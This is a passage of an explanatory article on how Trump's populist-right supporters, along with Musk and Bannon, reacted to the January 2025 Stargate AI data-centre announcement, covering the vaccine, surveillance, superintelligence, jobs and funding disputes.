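# The Populist-Right Backlash Against the Stargate AI Announcement, January 2025

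## The announcement and the coalition that received it

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, President Donald Trump appeared at the White House with three executives to announce Stargate, a private company that planned to spend $500 billion on data centres for artificial intelligence in the United States. Its owners were OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; the Japanese investment group SoftBank; the American software company Oracle; and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. Some of Trump's own supporters objected almost at once. Right-wing activists and broadcasters attacked the executives' promises, and Elon Musk, then one of Trump's closest advisers, said the partners did not have the money. Steve Bannon, the best-known critic of Silicon Valley in Trump's movement, focused on Musk rather than Stargate in his best-documented statement of that week.

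The quarrel did not stop construction. It matters because two groups that had joined to return Trump to office wanted very different things from the technology industry, and Stargate forced both to respond publicly to a large AI project the president had endorsed.

### Two factions

MAGA, short for "Make America Great Again", is the political movement around Trump. Its older wing is the populist right, which puts American workers first, wants low immigration and is hostile to elites. The American Conservative's *MAGA Must Resolve Tech vs. Populist Tensions* names Bannon as perhaps the populist right's most prominent leader and describes its base as mostly working-class white voters who blame globalisation and mass migration for ruining their communities. Bannon was Trump's White House chief strategist until Trump fired him in 2017. By 2025 he held no office and wanted none. His influence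 came from *War Room*, a political programme he broadcast for 22 hours a week, according to Inskeep's NPR interview *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025). He wanted Trump's second term to bring a crackdown on legal as well as illegal immigration, confrontation with China, and a tax cut for the working class with higher taxes on the rich.

The newer wing is the tech right, the Silicon Valley investors and founders who backed Trump in 2024. The writer Richard Hanania seems to have coined the term in a 2023 post about Musk and the investors David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, according to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025). Backing Trump was a break for Silicon Valley, which had sent 70 to 80 per cent of its political donations to Democrats since the turn of the millennium.

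Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that bad government policy had become the biggest threat to technology startups. They endorsed Trump later the same month, and Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) lists taxes, AI and cryptocurrency as their three grievances. Andreessen called a Biden administration proposal to tax unrealised capital gains, the rise in value of assets not yet sold, "the final straw". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen* (January 2025), he described the new administration's task as getting "the government boot off the neck" of the economy and the technology industry. He expected executive orders first, then legislation and changes to regulation.

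The populist right wanted to tax the rich, while the tech right had joined the coalition partly to avoid such a tax. The American Conservative lists dismantling the federal bureaucracy and bringing manufacturing back to America among their shared aims. In *Can Trump Hold the Tech Right and Populist Right Together?*, the free-market think tank R Street Institute added that they had common enemies in the Democratic Party and China, but it expected conflict over immigration, automation, energy and the power of the largest technology firms. Automation was the most awkward of these issues for an AI project, because many on the tech right built or funded labour-saving software while Trump and his vice president, J.D. Vance, were courting unions whose members feared for their jobs.

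Another difference, largely unrelated to economics, concerned transhumanism, the aim of using technology to take people beyond present human limits. On the populist right the word is usually an accusation. According to a commentary in The Japan Times (2025), Bannon thought an unregulated Silicon Valley meant a return of the globalism that Trump had campaigned against in 2016, and beyond that a possible "post-human future" in which the elite aspires to live as cyborgs. Even The American Conservative, which wanted the alliance to last, called the tech right basically a friend of civilisation but made an exception for "transhumanist" tendencies.

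The same article calls the populists a "beholden" faction, which turns out reliably and asks for little, and the technologists a "mercenary" one, which demands a lot in return for turning out. If that is right, Trump could disappoint the populists at less risk than the technologists, at least for a while. The article also warned that the populists would defect if the tech right refused to make concessions on immigration, which the two sides had already fought over once by then.

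### The visa dispute

That fight began on Sunday 22 December 2024, when people on the right attacked Trump's choice of Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist, as an adviser on AI policy, often with abuse of Indians in general. Krishnan favours admitting more skilled immigrants. The far-right activist Laura Loomer said this was "not America First policy" and accused the technology executives around Trump of trying to enrich themselves, as Price reported in *Divisions are forming among Trump supporters after Elon Musk sparks a debate* (2024). Sacks, whom Trump had already named as his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, argued back.

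The argument soon centred on the H-1B visa, a temporary permit that lets American employers hire foreign workers for skilled jobs. Technology companies say they cannot fill engineering posts without it, and Musk, who once held an H-1B, wrote of a "permanent shortage of excellent engineering talent". Opponents reply that companies use the programme to avoid hiring Americans, and Bannon wanted to end it. According to Axios' *Trump sides with Musk in H-1B fight* (2024), he told reporters that he had helped start the debate earlier in December with a post about the lack of support for Black and Hispanic communities in Big Tech.

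By the end of the week the two sides were barely arguing about visas. On Thursday Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Trump had chosen to lead a cost-cutting effort with Musk, blamed an American culture of "mediocrity". Just before midnight on Friday, Musk told a critic in an obscene reply that he would "go to war" over the visa programme. On Saturday Trump told the *New York Post* that he had "always liked the visas", although he had promised to abolish them in 2016 and his administration had tightened the rules on eligible jobs and wages late in his first term. Axios called this the first sign of Trump choosing between his richest advisers and his voters.

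Bannon did not accept that he had lost the dispute over visas. In an interview with the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, published on 8 January, he called Musk "a truly evil guy" and promised to have him "run out of here by Inauguration Day", as Axios reported in *Bannon vows to have Musk "run out" of the White House* (2025). Musk had spent roughly $277 million to help re-elect Trump, and Bannon said he had tolerated him until then because of the money. He objected to white South Africans such as Musk having any say in American affairs, and accused Musk of "techno-feudalism", his name for rule by a few owners of technology. He also claimed victory on the visas, saying "We blew him out of the water", but Confino pointed out in *Steve Bannon vows to demolish Elon Musk's political influence* (2025) that Trump had sided with Musk.

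The deadline passed and Musk stayed. By then Bannon had a different account of why the billionaires were there.

On 17 January, three days before the inauguration, Bannon spoke to Inskeep in the *War Room* studio. Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had been invited to sit behind Trump at the ceremony. Bannon said they were coming as captives, because Trump and his movement "broke them". He also told ABC News that their attendance was an "official surrender" (Bartash and Fayeulle, *Bannon says tech billionaires have 'surrendered' to Trump*, 2025).

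Bannon's claim that Zuckerberg and Bezos surrendered after the election is plausible, since both approached Trump then. But he also listed Andreessen, who had endorsed Trump in July 2024, almost four months before the vote. Bannon's account also doesn't explain Trump's position on visas. When Inskeep told him that Trump had agreed with the people Bannon called oligarchs and not with Bannon, he replied, "Let's see how that plays out."

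He was less hostile to Musk in that interview than his vow suggests. He credited Musk with backing Trump in 2024, seriously attempting to cut the federal government, and bringing money and a social media platform to the nationalist cause in Europe. Yet he called the wider disagreement with Silicon Valley "a fundamental chasm". He seems to have wanted Musk's resources but not his influence, and Musk had no reason to accept that arrangement.

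### The event of 21 January

Four days later Trump spoke in the Roosevelt Room. The organisers had put the event together within days, a person who knew of the planning told Ghaffary, Ford and Chang for *Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center* (2025). The official transcript, Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), shows that he stood with Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle; Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of SoftBank; and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. None of the three appears among the tech right's leaders in The American Conservative's account. They ran large companies that needed land, electricity and permits.

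Trump praised them all and singled out Altman as "by far the leading expert, based on everything I read". Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI, and was suing OpenAI at the time.

Trump's practical offer was help with electricity. "We have to get this stuff built," he said, promising to use "emergency declarations" to let the companies generate power at their own sites. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before. The first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, enough for hundreds of thousands of homes, and upgrading the supply to such a site can take years. When a reporter asked whether he would cancel President Biden's order opening federal land to data centres, Trump said no, it sounded like something he would like.

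Trump continued Biden's policy on building data centres, although he had rescinded Biden's main order on the safe development of AI within hours of taking office. Just Security's *What Just Happened* compares that order with the one on federal land for data centres, which Biden had signed only a week before he left office.

The executives thanked Trump and described what the money would bring, including jobs and cancer vaccines. Son went furthest, saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow. He presented both as good news. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

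Less than four weeks after the Christmas quarrel over H-1B visas, Trump was also asked whether he wanted to keep them. He said he was "sort of on both sides of the argument", but then argued for keeping them, citing the Stargate backers beside him, who he said needed engineers "like nobody has ever needed engineers".

### The money and the origins of the plan

OpenAI and SoftBank published the terms the same day in *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX would be the first equity investors. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations, and Son was chairman. Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia and Arm joined as technology partners. Stargate would start spending $100 billion "immediately".

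The $500 billion figure was less firm than it sounded. In the published terms, the new company "intends to invest" that amount over four years. Son called it a goal, while Trump said Stargate would invest "$500 billion at least". Trump and Son also disagreed about what the figure covered. Son said that he had promised $100 billion in December, that Trump had asked for $200 billion, and that he had now come back with $500 billion. Trump described the $500 billion as an addition to the earlier pledge.

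All of the money was to be private. OpenAI and SoftBank would each start with $19 billion, and Oracle and MGX with $7 billion each, according to a person familiar with the agreement who spoke to Ghaffary and colleagues. The companies declined to comment. Those stakes add up to $52 billion, about half of the first $100 billion. Son said the partners would finance each project separately with a mix of equity and debt, so much of the total depended on lenders who had not yet committed. Musk attacked the plan on this point within hours of the event.

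The plan was not new either. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) had relayed news of a "Stargate" supercomputer ten months earlier, at a fifth of the later price and with Microsoft as the partner. Altman spent about half a year looking for backers, and the venture took shape in mid-2024 in talks with Ellison and Son. The developer, a startup called Crusoe, began construction at Abilene in June 2024. According to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, Oracle originally planned to lease the site and pass it on to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. Oracle had also discussed Abilene with Musk before Altman became involved, but Musk chose Memphis for his data centre.

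Ellison told the White House audience that ten buildings were already under construction. Crusoe's first phase at the Abilene site had only two, and the second phase, begun after the announcement, brought the planned total to eight. By July 2026, however, the research group Epoch AI listed the site as operational and put its cost at $31.2 billion.

Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Nover in *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* that the project had started well before the new administration and that the event was mostly about giving it the White House's stamp of approval. The executives gave Trump far more credit. Ellison said that the work would be "simply impossible" without him, and Son said that the partners had signed their agreement on inauguration day and would not have decided to go ahead had Trump lost. The executives wanted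 permits, so they had good reason to credit him, and construction in Texas had started five months before the election. But White House support did have some value. Altman was still praising Trump's help with permits and energy that spring, and such help may matter more than a subsidy to a company that has to connect very large buildings to a power supply quickly.

Before the announcement, Stargate was a commercial plan that few people outside the industry had reason to follow. Once Trump had presented it as a sign of confidence in his presidency, any supporter who attacked it had to explain why Trump was wrong or blame someone else at the announcement.

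## Objections to what the executives promised, 21–24 January

Many of the first critics blamed Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle. He had discussed electronic health records in his opening remarks, but vaccines came up only after Trump asked Altman what AI would do for medical research. Altman said that people would see diseases cured "at an unprecedented rate" and suggested that the other two executives might say more. Ellison then said that "one of the most exciting things we're working on" was a cancer vaccine.

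### The 48-hour vaccine

According to Trump's official transcript, Ellison first said that AI could help detect cancer from a simple blood test, because small fragments of a tumour float in the blood. Doctors could then sequence the tumour's genes and design a vaccine for that patient, he said, and a robot using AI could make this mRNA vaccine "in about 48 hours".

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, is a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The COVID-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna use it to expose the immune system to a piece of the virus. Many on the right associated those vaccines with Operation Warp Speed, the programme from Trump's first term that sped them into use, and with later government and employer mandates. In December 2021 an audience booed Trump when he said he had received a booster.

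By January 2025 Trump had nominated Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent vaccine sceptic, as health secretary. Opponents of the vaccines expected a great deal from him, but some were uneasy. Science-Based Medicine's *Trouble in MAHA Paradise* quotes a complaint that the new administration was turning Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement away from vaccines and towards food and toxins.

Western Standard's *MAGA nation pushes back on digital ID, mRNA vaccines* collected reactions to Ellison from X. "Donald Trump will lose his base if he supports more mRNA vaccines," wrote a pro-Trump account called @sovereignbrah. Another supporter said they would "rather die from the Black Death" than take an mRNA shot. The right-wing commentator Evan Kilgore called the cancer vaccines "a BIG turn off for a lot of right-wingers" and said that Trump's base largely despised Trump for Operation Warp Speed.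 That claim is hard to reconcile with the election the same base had just won for him. Shannon Kroner, another critic on X, wanted Kennedy to come to the press room and remove Ellison from the building.

Posts like these don't show how many Trump voters objected. Western Standard printed a handful of striking ones, some from pseudonymous accounts, and a post can spread on X because people are mocking it. Online reaction was also mixed. Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Claims about AI-driven mRNA vaccines stirs up controversy* describes some users predicting a "mass extinction event" and others defending mRNA technology.

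Critics with medical credentials made more specific arguments. Robert Malone, an early mRNA researcher who became a leading critic of the COVID vaccines, wrote on 22 January that readers should "beware of grifters". His complaint was largely political. He asked whether this was the story Trump wanted to push two days into his term, and called for Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to deal with "an emergency narrative control problem". He also noted that Stargate, like Warp Speed, took its name from science fiction. Malone treated the episode as a mistake by Trump's staff, who had let the wrong guest speak, and this allowed him to attack the announcement without attacking Trump.

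Zeale's *Doctors, scientists condemn boast of AI creating 'personalized' mRNA cancer shots* quotes Malone alongside Peter McCullough, a cardiologist and another critic of the COVID vaccines. McCullough accepted that AI could help cancer doctors by collecting treatment records, reading scans and blood tests, and comparing treatment plans. He objected to the "48 hour jump" from those uses to an mRNA vaccine as the only treatment. Ellison had not said the vaccine would be the only treatment, but McCullough's objection to the jump was reasonable because Ellison named no trial, product or date.

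Nicolas Hulscher, an epidemiologist who writes for the same Substack newsletter as McCullough, warned that the tiny fat particles carrying the mRNA spread through the whole body and could cause harm far from the tumour. Vinay Prasad, a professor at the University of California San Francisco, expected AI to "do a lot of good things" but not to cure cancer. He thought the hard push for COVID shots had left a large part of the public unwilling to take any mRNA vaccine.

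On Allie Beth Stuckey's conservative Christian programme *Relatable*, her father, Ron Simmons, said Ellison was using the wrong word. He didn't want anyone "rushing out to try to figure out a 48-hour vaccine", since the last one, by his account, had taken six or seven months and had hurt a lot of people. Blaze Media's *Trump's new mRNA vaccine* reports the conversation, but its headline wrongly attributes a vaccine to Trump. Ellison had mentioned the vaccine as an example of what AI might do, and Stargate itself was a company for building data centres.

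Simmons was comparing two different things. His figure of six or seven months was for developing, testing and authorising COVID vaccines that would be the same for everyone, which actually took about eleven months, from January to December 2020. Ellison's figure of 48 hours was for making a dose for one patient.

Making that dose is one step in a longer process. Doctors take a sample of the tumour, and a laboratory sequences its genes and compares them with those of the patient's healthy tissue. Software then predicts which of the tumour's mutations produce protein fragments that the immune system could recognise. The manufacturer encodes those fragments in mRNA, then makes and checks the dose. A doctor injects it in the hope that the patient's immune cells will attack cells that carry the fragments. AI is useful for the prediction, and robots may shorten the manufacturing.

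None of this shows that the treatment works. To find out, researchers have to give such vaccines to groups of patients and wait, often for years, to see whether their cancers return or spread less than those of other patients. Because every dose is different, these trials test the method. If the method passed, new patients could receive newly designed doses without a new trial, and a 48-hour turnaround would then be valuable. Ellison went from saying that the vaccine could be "made" in 48 hours to saying that it would be "available" in 48 hours, and left out the years of trials. McCullough himself mentioned that Moderna was already testing mRNA products in cancer patients, so the idea had reached human trials but had not completed them.

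The comparison with the COVID shots is weaker. Healthy people took those to prevent an infection, and officials could argue for requiring them because the infection spreads. A personal cancer vaccine treats someone who already has a tumour and would be of no use to anyone else. Ellison did not propose to make anyone take it. A person with cancer may also reasonably accept risks that a healthy person would refuse.

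Hulscher's worry still applies, because both kinds of vaccine can use the same delivery particles. It is a reason to test cancer vaccines carefully, which American regulators already require. The Public Health Communications Collaborative points out that mRNA treatments go through the same safety screening and approval as other drugs, and that four years of research in millions of people found no evidence of widespread safety problems with the COVID vaccines. That evidence is reassuring about the particles but does not show that a cancer vaccine is safe or effective.

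### Surveillance

In September 2024, Zeale recounts, Ellison described a system in which AI would continually watch footage from police body cameras, car cameras and autonomous drones, and report on both police and citizens. He said everyone would then be on their "best behavior". On 22 January Michael O'Fallon, who posts as his organisation, Sovereign Nations, shared a video of the remark on X and commented that this was "what we voted against" in voting for Trump.

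Western Standard combined this fear with the one about vaccines, and listed "digital medical IDs" among the venture's top priorities. Ellison did not mention such IDs in his remarks at the White House. He talked about helping doctors with AI that reads health records, so that a doctor on a reservation could see how a doctor at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, would treat the same patient. A system like that needs detailed records on a great many people, and someone who distrusts Ellison on cameras has grounds to distrust him on records too.

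O'Fallon's objection is stronger than the evidence given for it. The September remark was about a product Ellison imagined, and it does not show that Stargate's partners planned to watch anyone. But a data centre can process camera footage as easily as tumour genes, and Simmons, who liked the project, assumed the Defense Department would use it too. Ellison was about to become part-owner of a very large amount of computing power through Oracle, and he had said in public that constant recording would improve people's conduct. Laws on how police and companies may use such footage would restrain him, but none of the speakers offered any when they described the project.

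### Superintelligence and transhumanism

Son's promise attracted less attention on X than Ellison's, although it was much larger. He said that AGI was coming very soon but "that's not the goal", and that superintelligence would follow and solve problems that "mankind would never, ever have thought" it could solve.

Jacob Leonard Rosenberg, an American-Israeli evangelical, took this to mean that AGI was a step towards the real aim, superintelligence. He supports that reading in All Israel News' *Stargate* by citing a speech Son gave the year before. In the speech, Son said that SoftBank's ultimate mission was "the evolution of humanity", that it would achieve this through an AI ten thousand times more intelligent than human wisdom, and that he thought he was "born to realize" it. He expected AGI by 2030 and superintelligence by 2035.

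Rosenberg accused Trump of putting the weight of the American government behind an attempt to build "a digital god", through which men would become like God. But he commended Trump for leaving the World Health Organization and securing the border, and he accepted that narrow AI, built for particular tasks, could do good.

Rosenberg is right about Son, whose words hardly allow a more modest reading. He is less convincing on transhumanism, because a person can want a very intelligent machine as a tool without wishing to merge with it, and he notes that Altman does not call himself a transhumanist. He also exaggerates Trump's role. In his headline, Trump directs the government to support the creation of superintelligence, but Trump had offered a privately funded company help with electricity and talked mostly about buildings, jobs and China. Rosenberg concedes that Trump had not said what he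 believed about superintelligence. Still, Trump answered "Fantastic" when Son, standing beside him, announced it.

The radio host Glenn Beck devoted a large part of his 23 January programme to Stargate. The producers' summary of the show, *WARNING*, has the full title "Anti-Humanists Swarm to Trump's Stargate Project". It begins with good news about Trump, including his soaring popularity and his moves against pushing the COVID-19 vaccine. According to the summary, Stargate would be either the greatest technological invention since electricity or "the downfall of society", and Beck went through its benefits and dangers. He and his guest Justin Haskins, of the free-market Heartland Institute, discussed a change that "could very well be the end of humanity and freedom". The more alarming phrases may be the producers' rather than Beck's.

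Beck feared that a machine could end human freedom, so his argument depended on Son being roughly right about the technology. Rosenberg objected to the ambition itself and thought it wrong to try even if Son failed. Rosenberg's religious objection was therefore harder to answer with promises of safety or cured diseases.

No dated transcript or clip of *War Room* discussing Stargate between 21 and 24 January has turned up, although Joe Allen, Bannon's technology editor, specialises in the same argument. Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming* ranks him among the world's foremost thinkers on AI, transhumanism and spirituality. The one dated clip from those days, in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon celebrates "blanket" pardons for January 6 insurrectionists* (2025), shows Bannon and the writer Julie Kelly on 21 January celebrating Trump's pardons for participants in the Capitol riot.

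Bannon's programme airs for 22 hours a week, so it probably mentioned Stargate, but what he or Allen said about it on air is unknown. Elsewhere, Bannon was focused on Musk that week, and he did not set out his case against the AI companies until the end of the month.

### Jobs

Trump said Stargate would create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". Altman said in a single sentence that AGI would be built in the United States and that the project would create "hundreds of thousands of jobs", even though it was meant to produce a substitute for workers.

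Samuel Hammond, an economist at a right-leaning technology think tank, made fun of the partners for promising both superhuman AI and new jobs. *Stargate AI-1*, an online commentary on the announcement, quotes him as saying that they were building "digital brains that can do anything human brains can do but better" and, by the way, creating over 100,000 good jobs. Arthur B, another commentator it quotes, expected "great American jobs" at first and mass unemployment eventually.

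Arthur B's joke suggests the most likely way to reconcile the two promises. The first jobs are in construction, and the losses come later, to other people, if the AI works. The promised 100,000 jobs are possible, since $500 billion comes to $5 million a job. Most of the money would go on chips and equipment, but if a tenth of it paid for building labour at $100,000 per worker per year, it would employ 125,000 people for four years. The figure therefore depends on the partners spending all the money, which they had only said they intended to do, and creating the jobs "almost immediately" depends on their spending it fast. Running a finished data centre also takes far fewer people than building it.

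In a television discussion transcribed as GoTranscript's *Elon Musk Criticizes Trump's AI Investment Plan*, a journalist recalled an earlier project by a Taiwanese manufacturer, apparently Foxconn's factory in Wisconsin, which the White House had also promoted heavily. It created far fewer jobs than its backers had first said. The journalist advised people to wait and see.

The clearest statements of the automation problem from those days came from people who follow AI closely. The MAGA posts were about injections, although automation should have been the populists' subject. One reason may be that Stargate's early jobs would go to electricians and builders, whom the populist right wants to help. The office workers whom AGI would threaten were a less obvious cause for the movement, and in January 2025 the threat to them was still a forecast.

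### The defenders

Many people on the right liked or tolerated the project. Simmons feared a rushed vaccine but said he was "really excited about seeing what happens". The Trump-supporting blogger culturalcourage, in *On the Flipside of the Stargate*, was "alarmed as well as optimistic" and surprised that Trump's first technology announcement featured Altman and Ellison, "two oligarchs not even prominent during the campaign".

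A 22 January post on McCullough's own Substack defended the alliance on practical grounds. Health & Freedom's *Capturing the Billionaire Nerds & Their A.I* (2025) relays its argument that the "Lords of Tech" were too rich and powerful to shun, that they would advance AI whatever anyone did, and that Trump was wiser to "corral them". This argument has the same weakness as Bannon's similar picture of the billionaires as captives, because corralling a company means setting conditions. When Trump presented Stargate, he asked the partners for little beyond building in America, which they already meant to do, and promised to make it "as easy as it can be". The journalist Derrick Broze concluded from the guest list that MAGA had become home to "the faux populist branch of Big Tech".

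Libertarians had a different reason to be pleased. The free-market magazine Reason (2025) reported the announcement alongside Trump's decision the day before to rescind Biden's 2023 order on AI, an order it said "would have significantly impeded" the technology's development. The order may have burdened some developers, but construction of Stargate's first site began while it was in force. According to Media Matters, the Fox Business host Charles Payne answered general criticism of Trump's ties to technology billionaires by saying that the "robber barons" had raised wages and life expectancy.

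The executives also defended the venture in an interview with Bret Baier, carried by Fox News Radio's *Common Ground*, calling it an investment that "impacts all of humanity". The White House mainly asked for trust. "The American people should take President Trump and those CEOs' words for it," its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said on Fox News (The Washington Times, 2025), and she promised that the investments would bring American jobs. She was replying to Musk, who had said that the money did not exist, rather than to Malone or Beck.

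## Musk's attack on the money and on Altman, and Bannon's attack on Musk

Elon Musk learned the details of Stargate from television, according to *How Sam Altman Outfoxed Elon Musk to Become Trump's AI Buddy*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima. Late on 21 January he replied on X, which he owns, to OpenAI's post about the venture: "They don't actually have the money." He then added, without naming his source, "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority."

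Musk ran a rival AI company, but he was also a White House official, with an office and email address there. He led the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort Trump had created by executive order the day before. DatacenterDynamics noted that it was unusual for a prominent official to dispute the flagship announcement of the president who had appointed him.

Altman began by flattering Musk as "the most inspiring entrepreneur of our time". On Wednesday 22 January he wrote more bluntly that Musk's claim about SoftBank was "wrong, as you surely know", and invited him to visit the site already under construction in Texas. He added that what was great for the country wasn't always "optimal for your companies", and said he hoped Musk would mostly put America first in his new role. In December Altman had said that using political power to hurt competitors would be "profoundly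 un-American" and that he didn't expect Musk to do it.

The invitation to Texas didn't rebut Musk's claim. A building site shows that somebody has paid for the work so far, but Musk was talking about the hundreds of billions of dollars still to come.

The two men soon began insulting each other. Altman had told Congress that he took no compensation from OpenAI, and Musk called him a liar, saying he now wanted $10 billion. Altman wrote that he didn't think Musk was "a nice person or treating us fairly", and later, "just one more mean tweet and then maybe you'll love yourself". Meanwhile, Altman had told his employees to "simply ignore" Musk (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk's criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*).

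At the World Economic Forum in Davos, CNBC asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about Musk's claim, and he replied, "all I know is I'm good for my $80 billion". The fuller interview in *Satya Nadella says he's 'good for $80 billion'* (Pringle, 2025) shows that he was talking about Microsoft's spending on its own data centres, not vouching for Stargate. He said he was "not particularly in the details" of what Stargate's backers were investing. Musk agreed that Nadella "definitely does have the money". *Stargate AI-1* concludes that the companies could collectively pay, but it counts Microsoft and Nvidia, which had joined as technology partners and not as equity investors.

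On 21 January Trump had promised "$500 billion at least". On the afternoon of 23 January, reporters asked him about the dispute twice. The first asked whether Musk's claim was true, and Trump said of the money, "I don't know if they do", according to the transcript *Remarks by President Trump at Executive Order Signing* (2025). He pointed out that the government was putting up nothing, and said the partners were "very rich people, so I hope they do".

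Another reporter then asked Trump whether Musk's criticism of the deal bothered him. "No, it doesn't," Trump said. "He hates one of the people in the deal." He added that he had "certain hatreds of people too". Trump didn't name the person, but the notes to the official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks at a Document Signing Ceremony and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), identify him as Altman.

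Most news reports quoted the second answer. Treating the dispute as a personal grudge allowed Trump to keep both Musk and Stargate. But Musk could hate Altman and still be right about the money, and Trump had not ruled that out in his first answer. Trump was not quite willing to take the executives' word for it, although his press secretary was asking Americans to do so.

### Altman's place beside Trump

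Musk and Altman were among the founders of OpenAI in 2015, and Musk left its board in 2018. OpenAI says he left after failing to take control of the company. Musk says OpenAI betrayed its purpose as a non-profit by forming a multibillion-dollar partnership with Microsoft. He sued Altman and OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the suit a few months later and filed it again in August. By then he was also competing with them through xAI, which Quartz's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman's personal feud* values at $50 billion, and investment in computers for OpenAI made it harder for xAI to compete.

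Musk's closeness to Trump had kept Altman at a distance from the president-elect after the election. Other technology executives flew to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, while Altman worked through intermediaries. In one meeting, Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, shouted at Altman for being a leftist. A $1 million gift to the inaugural fund bought Altman a ticket to the ceremony, but he watched from an overflow room while Musk sat near Trump. Altman appeared at the White House the next day.

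OpenAI had worked to win Trump's support for months before the Stargate announcement. Its executives met him in Las Vegas in June 2024, showed him Sora, its unreleased video generator, and argued that America needed to build faster to beat China. After the election, the company hired Jeff Miller, a lobbyist well connected in MAGA, and Chris LaCivita, who had advised Trump's campaign. Larry Ellison, who had known Trump for years, vouched for Altman.

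Altman's opponents had plenty of past statements and donations to use against him. In 2016 he endorsed Hillary Clinton and called Trump "an unprecedented threat to America". In another post that year he wrote that anyone familiar with Germany in the 1930s would find it "chilling to watch Trump in action". He gave at least $600,000 to Democratic and progressive causes in 2020, and $200,000 to Joe Biden's re-election campaign in 2023. Musk also found and circulated an old post in which Altman thanked Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and large Democratic donor, for helping to keep Trump from winning in 2020.

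On 22 January Altman wrote that watching Trump more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him" and that he regretted falling into the "npc trap". An NPC, or non-player character, is a scripted video game character, and the term is used online to insult people who unthinkingly repeat common opinions. Altman wrote that he wouldn't agree with Trump on everything but thought Trump would be "incredible for the country in many ways".

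The timing was convenient, a day after Trump had praised Altman on television and in the middle of Musk's attack. But it wasn't a complete reversal. In 2016 Altman had also written that Trump was "right about some big things", including slow economic growth, and he had since come to dislike Biden's restrictions on exporting AI chips, which blocked his plans in the Middle East. He seems to have wanted help with building for some time and to have found that Trump would give it.

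Musk complained that Altman had no money for the project, had turned a charity into a business and had lied about what he would earn from it. The populist right complained instead about his loyalty. Mike Cernovich, a right-wing blogger, called Altman "a far left wing radical" who had spent "untold amounts of money to frame Trump" and had "backed the coups". The Dallas Express, a conservative news site, wrote that Altman's "longtime ties to far-left causes" were raising concern, and listed his donations to Biden, Kamala Harris and Senator Cory Booker.

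Musk helped spread the loyalty complaint because it was useful to him. He was an odd person to spread it, since Trump had publicly mocked him as recently as 2022. Cernovich's version goes far beyond the evidence. Altman had made political donations and written hostile posts, but these don't show that he framed anyone or supported a coup.

None of these objections was to the technology. Musk was building his own large data centre in Memphis, and a critic who disliked Altman's donations had no reason to object if a loyal Republican built the same thing. The attack on Altman did not help the people who were worried about superintelligence or vaccines that week.

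### Bannon's complaint

Steve Bannon attacked Musk in comments to Politico on Wednesday 22 January, even though he had more reason than most to welcome criticism of Altman's project. That week he was calling the technology leaders at the inauguration "oligarchs" who did not believe in self-government.

Bannon said Musk had "brought in his own personal vendetta", according to The Hill's *Musk out of line questioning Stargate investment announcement, Bannon says*. "I've never seen action like this in my life," he said. He wanted Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to "sit him down" and "sort it out immediately". The Daily Beast's *Bannon Rails Against Musk for Putting 'Personal Vendetta' Over Trump's Agenda* quotes Bannon at greater length. He said something was "fundamentally wrong" with Musk's understanding of the structure he now worked in. "This is not Silicon Valley," Bannon said.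 "This is not tech bros."

Bannon was in Manhattan that day for a court hearing. Raw Story's *Steve Bannon attacks 'out of control' Elon Musk outside of court hearing* describes a reporter asking him there whether Musk had undercut Trump. The Daily Beast quotes Bannon as saying, in what appears to be the same exchange, "Elon's gotta make peace with the president." He complained that Musk put the money at $10 billion while the president put it at $500 billion, and concluded, "Can't have that in the White House."

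Bannon argued that when a president and his adviser give different figures in public, the adviser is at fault. He didn't claim to know how much money SoftBank had, and his argument didn't depend on the project being about AI. The argument became harder to defend the next day, when Trump said he didn't know whether the partners had the money.

On 23 January, Bannon told The Washington Times that Musk had "lost the plot on his remit", which was to dismantle the federal bureaucracy and find the $1 trillion in cuts he had promised Trump. Bannon accused him of "bringing a local Silicon Valley, a feud, into the West Wing". He said that even people like himself, who were no fans of Musk, were rooting for Musk to succeed at the cuts. He also thought the episode disproved talk of a "co-presidency".

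Bannon's position was therefore more consistent than it looks. Since before the inauguration he had wanted Musk's money and energy but not his influence, and Musk was now using that influence against Trump. Siding with the announcement also let Bannon attack Musk and defend the president at once, which he could not do in the H-1B dispute because Trump had taken Musk's side. If he had criticised the project itself, he would have been publicly disagreeing with Trump two days into the term, as Musk was.

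In the remarks quoted that week, Bannon called Stargate "the joint venture" without saying what it was for. He didn't mention the promises of AGI or who would control it. But he didn't praise Altman or the project either, and it would be a mistake to count him among Stargate's supporters.

### The White House and Musk's departure

Other conservatives were losing patience with Musk. Erick Erickson, a radio host, said on his show that Musk needed an "intervention". "I think he's becoming Icarus," he added, referring to the figure in Greek myth who flew too close to the sun.

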